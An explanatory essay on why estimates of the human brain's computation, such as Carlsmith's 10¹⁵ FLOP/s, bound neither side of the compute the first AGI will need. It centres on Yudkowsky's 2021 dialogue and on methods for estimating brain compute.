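# Why the efficiency of the human brain's software does not bound the compute needed for AGI

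## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks humans can, about as well as humans do, though definitions vary. Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive start from the human brain, the one undisputed case of general intelligence. A forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, works out when computers will perform as many, and expects AGI around then.

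In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that inference. He argued that the brain's software wastes most of the operations it performs, that computer chips have abilities neurons lack, and that the first AGI will use computation differently from a brain. If he is right, X is neither a floor (an amount below which AGI is impossible) nor a ceiling (an amount that is sure to be enough).

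Forecasters were drawing the inference long before the current wave of AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *Power and Presence* that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also used the brain's processing power to estimate when hardware would match it, but he treated creating the software as a separate question. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, called this date the point of "human-level hardware". She wrote that estimating it requires knowing the price of hardware, how fast that price falls, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone is likely to pay.

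*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, still assumes that the hardest tasks to automate need about as much computation as a human brain performs. It then raises the brain's figure roughly thirtyfold, on the grounds that the brain is "highly efficient", and uses the result as a minimum, with a hundredfold uncertainty either way. Yudkowsky's argument would lower the estimate instead, so it matters a good deal what "efficient" means.

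### Compute and efficiency

These forecasts usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, and "compute" commonly means an amount of computation counted this way. People are very slow at arithmetic, and Moravec put human ability at general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 14 zeros), according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The supercomputer El Capitan exceeds 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). A computer must also store information and move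 it quickly, but Carlsmith assumes that memory and connections are good enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

The compute needed to run an AI system is separate from the compute needed to produce it. ResNet-152, a program that can recognise a dog in a photograph, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image, but training it, the process by which it learned from examples, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. Running compute is the rate at which the finished system works, in FLOP/s; training compute is the total used to make it, in FLOP. Because the units differ, a brain's FLOP/s can't be compared directly with the FLOP of a training run, though newcomers often do this. Dividing the second by the first gives a length of time, so a machine running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would take about four months to complete a training run of 10²³ FLOP.

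Brain compute is the FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a human brain does in the same way the brain does it. Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any such figure has to convert what they do into FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and other estimates differ from it by orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to illustrate what can be learned from a figure of this kind. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river, and knows of only one bridge there, can count its bricks. If it has 100,000, then 100,000 are enough. The count does not give the fewest bricks that could span the river, because nobody has worked out the limits of bridge-building. The corresponding quantity for minds is minimum compute, the least compute with which any possible program, running on a specified kind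 of machine, could match human performance.

Software efficiency is the minimum compute needed for a given performance, divided by the compute that a system uses to achieve it. For example, two people with equally quick eyes and hands might look up a name in a printed alphabetical directory of a million names. One reads from the first page and looks at about 500,000 names, on average, before reaching the right one. The other opens the book in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats the procedure with the remaining half, which takes about 20 looks. If no method needs fewer than 20, reading from the front has a software efficiency of 20 in 500,000, or 0.004%.

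Hardware efficiency measures how little energy, time or space a physical device needs for each operation. Two phones can run the same app, step for step, while one uses twice as much energy. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) put the graphics chips of its day at about one nanojoule (a billionth of a joule) per FLOP. *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the brain as a physical learning machine, likewise lists energy, space and speed efficiency separately from software efficiency, which it names but does not directly address.

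This distinction matters for the adjustment in *GATE*. The brain runs on only about 20 watts, but a brain could use almost no energy per operation and still perform a hundred times more operations than its tasks require. If "highly efficient" refers to energy, the brain's efficiency is no reason to raise an estimate of the operations a computer must perform.

X itself is ambiguous in a related way. Carlsmith found that people who speak of the compute "equivalent" to a brain may mean any of several quantities. One is minimum compute, which is the least needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Another is the compute needed by a system that works in a brain-like way, which is close to brain compute. A third is the compute needed by a system that real engineers and training processes could find. (Carlsmith's remaining category, looser analogies with manufactured computers, either reduces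 to one of these or has problems of its own.) A forecast of AGI needs the third quantity, whereas neuroscience offers evidence about brain compute. Most of the dispute is about whether a forecaster can infer much about the third quantity from brain compute.

### The dialogue of December 2021

Yudkowsky published his argument, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 December 2021. It was part of a series called *2021 MIRI Conversations*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He was responding to a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052.

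Cotra's report used a more elaborate method than Moravec did. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says the report estimated how large an artificial neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a great many internal numbers) would correspond to a human brain, then how many examples such a network would need in training, and from these the total training compute. It then used the trend in hardware to estimate a date. Moravec had treated the figure for the brain as the target, whereas Cotra used it as one input to a calculation of training compute. In both cases the figure is a biological anchor, a quantity from biology that serves as the starting point for a forecast, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to both uses.

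The text is an invented conversation in dated scenes that run from 1988 to 2020. A character named Eliezer argues first with Hans Moravec, then with an anonymous person who has added up all the computation in the evolution of brains, and finally with "OpenPhil", who stands for Open Philanthropy. A sceptic called Humbali keeps interrupting to ask how Eliezer can be so confident and what happens if he is wrong. Humbali does not represent any of the others, and near the end Eliezer assures OpenPhil that he is not accusing the organisation of arguing that way.

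Yudkowsky invented the lines he gives to Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He marks some of them with labels such as "Imaginary Moravec" and "Imaginary OpenPhil", but many carry only the plain name. He also notes in the first scene that the real Yudkowsky was eight years old in 1988. When OpenPhil has to explain how its model fits the past, Yudkowsky instead writes that he cannot predict what they would say. He presents one exchange, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004, as having really happened.

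The dialogue is therefore good evidence of Yudkowsky's views but not of his opponents'. Carlsmith notes that the real Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised that the right software might be very hard to create and offered further arguments on the point. Readers also complained. When Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Moravec might have updated a failing argument between 1988 and 1998, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this was uncharitable and most likely based on a misreading. This doesn't settle whether the inference from X is sound, because a dialogue that misrepresents Moravec could still contain a good objection to a forecast made today.

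### The five premises

Taken out of the conversation and put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The software of the human brain is far less efficient than the theoretical maximum.
2. Chips can carry out long chains of steps one after another, and can do exact arithmetic, in ways that neurons cannot.
3. So a mind as capable as a human one could, in principle, run on less compute than a brain.
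4. The compute that the first AGI uses will depend on what its builders know, and biology does not reveal what they will know.
5. So brain compute bounds the compute of the first AGI on neither side.

The numbered list of premises is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky makes these points over many pages, in reply to different characters, and doesn't call any of them premises. The third and fifth are conclusions from the ones before them. Premises 1 to 3 concern what is possible, while 4 and 5 concern what people will build, and someone can accept the first three without the last two.

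In its central sentence on premise 1, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* claims that the brain's software "is not going to be 100% efficient compared to the theoretical maximum", and it also rules out 10% and 1%. At 1% efficiency, some possible program would do the brain's work with a hundredth of the operations, so if brain compute were 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that program would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. Yudkowsky claims that the true efficiency is below 1% even before counting any advantage of chips over neurons, so premise 1 is about waste on the brain's own kind of hardware.

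Premise 2 concerns the difference in hardware between brains and chips. A fast serial processor can do a thousand parallel operations one at a time, but a thousand slow processors running in parallel cannot in general do a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. Yudkowsky sees a similar asymmetry between exact and noisy components. The minimum compute needed could therefore be lower on a chip than on anything built like a brain. This gives premise 3 two independent supports. Even if the brain's program were the best possible one for slow, noisy neurons, a better program for chips might still exist. And even if chips had no advantage, a more efficient program would still be possible if the brain's program is wasteful.

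Premise 3 is enough to remove the lower bound, but not the upper bound, because engineers can't use a program that needs little compute if nobody knows how to write it. Even Carlsmith, whose estimates are meant to show how much compute is enough, adds the condition that one has the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

Premise 4 concerns that condition. In the *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* scene with Moravec, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and Eliezer tells Moravec that "we know almost nothing" about the third. As knowledge grows, AGI requires less computing power. Meanwhile, the available computing power rises, and AGI becomes possible when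 it meets the requirement. Measuring the brain does not show how high the requirement starts or how quickly it falls.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the point uses energy. A brain consumes about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. This is obviously absurd because people know roughly how differently brains and chips use energy. They know far less about how brains and future AGIs use computation, and in his view only this ignorance makes comparing operations look more reasonable than comparing watts. The analogy shows that a shared unit isn't enough to justify a forecast, but not that operations are as uninformative as watts. Operations are closer to the work a mind does, so a defender of biological anchors can fairly ask for further argument.

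Premise 5 covers both directions. Eliezer tells Moravec that when the hardware is good enough for someone to work out how to build AGI, the builders may use less computing power than a human brain or more, and nobody can even call the two outcomes equally likely. OpenPhil later presses him on this. He has called the 2050 estimate too late, which suggests that the assumed route to AGI would work and that people will sooner find one that needs less compute. He has also denied that the estimate is even a soft upper bound, which suggests that the assumed route might fail. OpenPhil asks him to pick one. Eliezer concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that the biological estimate is very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. The second is that his own view of AI makes Open Philanthropy's dates look too late. The five premises support only the first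 claim.

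## What a figure for the brain's efficiency can and cannot bound

If Yudkowsky's first premise is right and the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, then the minimum compute for AGI is less than a hundredth of the brain's compute. The first AGI could still use more than a hundredth, because the brain's efficiency has no bearing on how close to the minimum the first AGI will come.

A little algebra makes this plain. By the definition of software efficiency, minimum compute equals brain compute multiplied by the brain's software efficiency. In the same way, minimum compute equals the AGI's compute multiplied by the AGI's software efficiency. If the brain and the AGI do the same tasks, and the same kind of machine serves as the yardstick for both, the minimum is one number, and the two products are equal. Dividing by the AGI's efficiency gives:

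AGI compute = brain compute × (brain's software efficiency ÷ AGI's software efficiency)

The formula is a reconstruction that neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith writes down. It is true by definition, so it can't be evidence for anything, but it shows what a forecaster has to know. That includes the efficiency of software that nobody has written yet, which isn't a fact about biology.

In the earlier example, the brain uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its software is 1% efficient, so the minimum is 10¹³ FLOP/s. An AGI whose software is 10% efficient needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of what the brain uses. An AGI whose software is 0.01% efficient needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times what the brain uses. These requirements differ by a factor of a thousand even though the figures for the brain are the same. The table repeats the calculation for other efficiencies, with brain compute fixed at 10¹⁵ and all amounts in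 FLOP/s.

| Brain's software efficiency | Minimum compute | AGI at 10% | AGI at 1% | AGI at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| 0.01% | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |

### Floors and ceilings

The top row is the case most favourable to biological anchors. If the brain's software were perfect, no AGI could use less compute than the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An AGI could still need far more, because engineers who wrote software at 0.01% efficiency would need ten thousand times as much compute as the brain.

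Yudkowsky's "not 1%" is an upper bound on the brain's efficiency. If the brain's compute is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this bound puts the minimum for AGI below 10¹³ FLOP/s, but the minimum could be far lower, since the true efficiency might be 0.5% or one part in a billion. The figure therefore sets no lower bound on the compute AGI needs, not even 10¹³ FLOP/s. A lower bound would require a minimum value for the brain's efficiency. If someone showed that the brain's software is at least 10% efficient, for instance, AGI would need at least 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

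To set a ceiling, a forecaster needs to know that the first AGI's software won't be too inefficient. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI-alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave one set of sufficient assumptions. The first is that soon after a given amount of compute becomes available, people always find the best algorithm for it that they are able to discover. The second is that evolution could not discover any algorithm that people can't. Engineers with as much compute as a brain would then soon have software at least as good as the brain's, so brain compute would be a ceiling. Kosoy was working out the implications of another commenter's model and had doubts about it. In the dialogue itself, Yudkowsky offers a looser version on Moravec's behalf, that human engineers are not so incompetent compared with biology that they would need more than one or two orders of magnitude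 of extra compute. That would put the ceiling at 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Measurements of neurons could not confirm either version, because both make claims about engineers.

Some evidence suggests that a ceiling of this kind means little without the software. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four hundred times his central estimate for the brain, and nobody had AGI. On the worked figures above, software with an efficiency of 0.0025% would have been enough to run an AGI on that machine. The estimate for the brain may be too low. But Carlsmith also points out that the compute needed to run a system can be available while the compute and data needed to train it are far out of reach. So what was missing in 2020 may have been training compute or data rather than a clever idea.

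### The brain as an existence proof

The brain is a working general intelligence, so a computer that carried out the same computation would be one too. The minimum compute needed for AGI therefore can't exceed the compute the brain uses.

Humbali, the sceptic in the dialogue, objects that we have only one existence proof of general intelligence, so perhaps the only way to get it in a computer is to simulate the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, which would take far more operations than Moravec allowed for. This possibility is coherent, but it is an objection to Moravec's estimate, not to the existence proof. If all that chemistry matters, doing what the brain does in the brain's way takes more compute than Moravec thought, and the upper limit on the minimum compute needed for AGI rises accordingly.

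Yudkowsky replies by distinguishing two ways an estimate of brain compute might be too low. He would not be astonished if long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons, turned out to be important and to take a lot of computation, but he would be if every neurotransmitter molecule mattered and no simpler design could do the job. The formula shows that a higher figure for the brain is not automatically a reason to expect AGI later. Suppose neuroscientists discover an overlooked mechanism and raise brain compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If a program could do that mechanism's work with less compute, the minimum stays at 10¹³, the brain's efficiency falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the AGI's requirement does not change. The requirement rises only if no program could do the mechanism's work with less compute.

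Carlsmith's brick bridge analogy has a second version that is closer to the real situation. In the first, a builder who counts the bricks in an old bridge learns how many are enough, but not the fewest that would do. In the second, the old bridge is made of steel, so the builder must first work out how many bricks it takes to do what a given amount of steel does, much as a forecaster must convert the activity of neurons into FLOP/s. If the conversion is right, the result is again a number of bricks that is enough.

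Carlsmith's analogy can be extended to a town where nobody has built a bridge before. Its builders might use 500,000 bricks before they had a bridge that stood, or one of them might understand arches and manage with 20,000. They might also own 100,000 bricks for years and still have no bridge. The old bridge shows that building one is possible, but it is weak evidence of how many bricks their first attempt will use, because that depends on what they know about building.

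Evidence from the brain tends to show that an amount of compute is enough, rather than that it is strictly required, because, as Carlsmith observes, the former is easier to show. It takes only one working example, whereas showing that an amount is required means ruling out every possible program that uses less. Carlsmith declined to estimate the minimum, calling it "a can of worms", and compared the problem to guessing how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would use if asked to match human performance.

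When Yudkowsky thinks about how far progress could go, he imagines a "Textbook from the Future" that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Every home computer of that year was more than a million times slower than the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so if the book describes a mind as capable as ours, the brain's efficiency is below one in a million. The textbook is imaginary, so the example shows only his intuition about how far below the brain's figure the required compute could fall.

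### Is there a theoretical maximum?

All of this assumes that "the theoretical maximum" in premise 1 is a definite number, which it is only once someone has specified which tasks count, what machine performs them, how much memory the machine has and whether it must be able to learn.

Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, usually with a deadline. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The deadline matters because FLOP/s is a rate. A program that performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to finish in an hour, but only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to finish in ten hours. A forecaster who accepts an AGI that thinks as well as a person at a tenth of the speed therefore lowers the minimum FLOP/s tenfold, even if the software is no more efficient.

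The list of tasks matters more, because the machine has to do everything on it, so the most demanding task sets the minimum compute. The brain is extremely inefficient at long multiplication. But Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on his report, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. A single task like that would raise the minimum to near brain compute, however inefficient the brain was at everything else. Carlsmith reports the suggestion but does not investigate it. If it is right, premise 1 could be false of human performance as a whole even if it is true of most of what people do.

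A count of operations also depends on what the machine can do in one operation. A machine with a built-in instruction for "think like a human for one second" would need only one operation per second. Similarly, theorists can cut the number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) takes by any constant factor if they let it handle larger chunks of information at each step. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2002) timed every program on the same machine, which excludes this trick, and he remarked that using it "is cheating somewhat anyway". Comparisons between brains and chips must also specify the hardware. Yudkowsky's 1% compares the brain with the best program for the brain's own kind of hardware. If the best program for a chip needs a tenth as many operations as that program, the minimum on a chip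 is 10¹² FLOP/s instead of 10¹³, and the brain's efficiency by that standard is 0.1%.

The minimum number of operations a task requires depends on how much memory is available. In principle, a programmer could replace thinking with a giant look-up table that lists every possible input alongside the right response. The machine would need very few operations to find an entry and read it out, and any brain would be extremely inefficient by comparison. But a table covering every possible 1,000-bit message, or about 125 characters of plain text, would need around 10³⁰¹ entries, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Carlsmith rules out such cases by assuming that memory is adequate but not "in unrealistically extreme abundance". Even under that assumption, the minimum varies with memory, because ordinary programs also save operations by storing results they would otherwise have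 to recompute. Anyone who claims that the brain is 1% efficient should therefore specify how much memory they are assuming.

Finally, people learn while they work. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain includes compute for the changes in the connections between neurons that make learning possible. A program that did every task on the list but never changed could do without that compute, though many people would hesitate to call it a general intelligence. Producing the program also takes compute. Engineers can often reduce the compute a system needs to run by using more to train it. The look-up table is the extreme case, since consulting it takes almost no compute but filling it in is impossible. So the program with the lowest running compute may well not be the one with the lowest training compute. The formula above is about running compute. A similar formula for training compute would need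 its own efficiencies, and the brain's 1% would not apply to it. Even the separation between training and running is a feature of current methods. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he expected AGIs to learn while thinking, without a separate training phase.

### Problems that have no best program

A more basic worry is that some problems have no fastest program, so a program's efficiency at solving them can't be stated as a percentage of the maximum. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that such problems exist. Given any program that solves one, there is another that solves it much faster on all but a finite number of inputs, and this speedup can be repeated without end. Hutter notes that the programs in this sequence get longer as they get faster, and that no procedure can generate the whole sequence.

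Blum's speedup theorem is unlikely to affect premise 1 in practice. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) describes the problems the theorem covers as artificial constructions built to prove it, and reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves like them. This belief is unproven, and the paper calls the general question of whether a best program exists difficult and open.

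Blum's theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, whereas people read a finite amount, answer by a deadline and have finite memories. For a fixed set of human tasks and a fixed machine and memory, at least one program does the job if a computer can do what a brain does and the memory is big enough to hold that program. The number of operations each such program needs in the worst case is a positive whole number. Any nonempty collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member, so there is a minimum number of operations for these tasks. The theorem's endless sequence of ever-longer programs is also impossible here, because only finitely many programs fit into a fixed memory.

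We can know that a task has a minimum compute requirement without knowing what it is. This is true even of matrix multiplication, a very well-defined and well-studied task that combines two square grids of numbers into a third. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes about two billion operations. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether there was a method whose number of operations grows only about as fast as n² log n, where n is the number of rows. If there is one, and it has no large hidden overhead, it would need around ten million operations for these grids, and the standard method would be about 0.5% efficient. But Hutter pointed out that hidden overhead made one existing method slower than the standard one at every size people met in practice, even though it was faster for large enough grids.

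Hutter's own result does not get round this ignorance in practice. He described a single program that can solve any well-defined problem to within a factor of five of the speed of the best program that anyone could prove correct. It spends a tenth of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs to find programs that provably solve the problem within a known time, a tenth calculating those times, and the remaining 80% running whichever program currently looks fastest. For big enough inputs, this would deliver a software efficiency of around 20% with no insight into the problem. But the search also takes a fixed number of steps, which roughly doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of only 500 bits, about 60 characters, it is already more than 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* remarks that constants beyond that size "do not even make sense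 within this universe". Hutter adds that his theorem is no help with poorly specified problems, and doing what a person can do, about as well, is a poorly specified problem.

How much these difficulties matter depends on the argument. A forecaster who uses brain compute as a lower bound on the compute needed for AGI has to show that no program within the memory limit does much better than the brain, and there is no known way to show that for anything as broad as human thought. Yudkowsky needs good reason to believe that at least one program within that limit does much better. Comparing an AGI with a brain doesn't require knowing the theoretical minimum compute, because the minimum appears in both efficiencies and cancels. If the AGI's software gets ten times as much done per operation as the brain's does, the AGI needs a tenth of the compute.

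## How much computation the brain performs

Forecasters who compare an AGI with a brain need an estimate of the brain's computation, because nobody can measure it directly. The 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the worked examples comes from the middle of a wide range. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four estimation methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscience has no consensus on the question.

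| Method | Starting point | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The signals that brain cells send each other | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | The retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 10²² |
| Communication | The traffic along the brain's connections | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### Counting events at synapses

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses. There the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Carlsmith's mechanistic method assumes that whatever happens inside a cell affects behaviour only through the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

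The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. If each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

Many older estimates of the brain's computation assumed around 100 spikes per second, which by itself makes them at least a hundred times larger. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith relies mainly on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains may show higher rates partly because they miss neurons that rarely fire.

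The next step is to estimate how many FLOP each event requires. The minimum is one, for adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100, which covers an estimated 40 FLOP for modeling how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for complications he may have missed. The low end is therefore 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

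Synapses also change as people learn. In one classic family of models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. Slower changes add little compute. Over two weeks, for example, adult mice gained and lost only 3–5% of their dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning takes no more than 100 FLOP per synaptic event, which keeps the total within the same range, but he counts learning among the largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain might also be tuning its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. The brain has considerably more ion channels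 than synapses.

Carlsmith adds no computation to his estimate for the brain's other signals, though some clearly matter to behaviour. Neuropeptides, which are hormone-like molecules, spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells, and a neuron may fire about 400 times for each packet it releases. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. He is less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a model might have to update them a thousand times a second instead of once.

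### Deciding when to fire

A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Most models recalculate a neuron's state at fixed intervals, often a thousand or more times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Simulating neurons can therefore take as much compute as simulating synapses, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons. The amount depends on which model of a neuron is good enough.

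| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial networks, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which imitates many known firing patterns with two equations | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the membrane | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

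Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more than the brain's tasks require. The last row is the main evidence he found for a much higher figure. It concerns dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its inputs, which may do some computation before signals reach the cell body.

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a single layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith found this suggestive but gave it limited weight because the work was new and unpublished when he wrote, a smaller network might do as well, and this one had to reproduce voltages and the timing of individual spikes with a precision the brain may not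 use. A system can also take a lot of computation to predict without doing much useful computation itself, as with a hurricane.

As a direct test, Beniaguev's group proposed teaching a living neuron to do something that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

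Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear step, such as a threshold, that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more non-linear steps than inputs, so under these assumptions they multiply the computation by about 11 at most.

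The argument works if the model already processes every input at every time-step, but the comparison changes if it processes an input only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike per second, gets one spike per millisecond on average. If processing that spike takes one FLOP, recalculating 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, would increase the compute needed about a thousandfold. Carlsmith thinks a more efficient program might avoid most of those recalculations.

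The mechanistic method can also give an estimate that is far too high. Someone who didn't understand computers might apply it to the V100 graphics chip by counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a billion ticks per second, the estimate would be 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Experiments suggest that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be able to track those instead of the individual cells. Carlsmith found the arguments that his range is too high more persuasive than the arguments that it is too low.

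### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method takes the computation engineers need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, which in his experience of robot vision required about 100 calculations per detection. The retina has a million output cells, each making ten detections per second, so its total is 10⁹ calculations per second.

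The retina does more than this, such as anticipating the movement of objects and adapting to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells imply 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, though these figures depend heavily on how much of a network the cells can share. One network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but according to one of its creators it could predict 2,500 cells with 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the lower figure per cell but said he had no clear idea how many cells to assume.

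Carlsmith then had to choose a multiplier to scale up from the retina to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and about 4,000 times the energy use. The result ranges from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Disagreement about the retina accounts for five of those eight orders of magnitude, and the choice of multiplier accounts for the other three. The retina is also less adaptable than the rest of the brain and sends signals mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many feedback connections. Carlsmith therefore gave this method less weight than the mechanistic one. He took similar estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

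### Energy and communication

Landauer's principle suggests a ceiling on the brain's computation. Under this principle, erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* puts the limit at 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Treating either number as a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain assumes that one FLOP can replace at least one of these operations. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more FLOP/s than this ceiling, though he doesn't regard the method as airtight. The ceiling is probably far above what the brain actually computes, because one study put the energy use of cells and synapses at 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum.

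The communication method starts from the number of signals that cross the brain's connections each second, which AI Impacts estimates at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The few computers AI Impacts examined had about 1.7 × 10⁹ such crossings per second for each 10¹² FLOP/s of arithmetic. At the same ratio, the brain would be equivalent to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers chose the balance between arithmetic and communication in those machines, and the balance that evolved in the brain may be very different. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates and mentioned them mainly to encourage further work.

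### One brain on two kinds of machine

The basic calculation counts no FLOPs for a synapse that receives no spike. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the computation for idle synapses as an engineering problem and leaves it out. A forecaster can leave it out for some computers but not for others.

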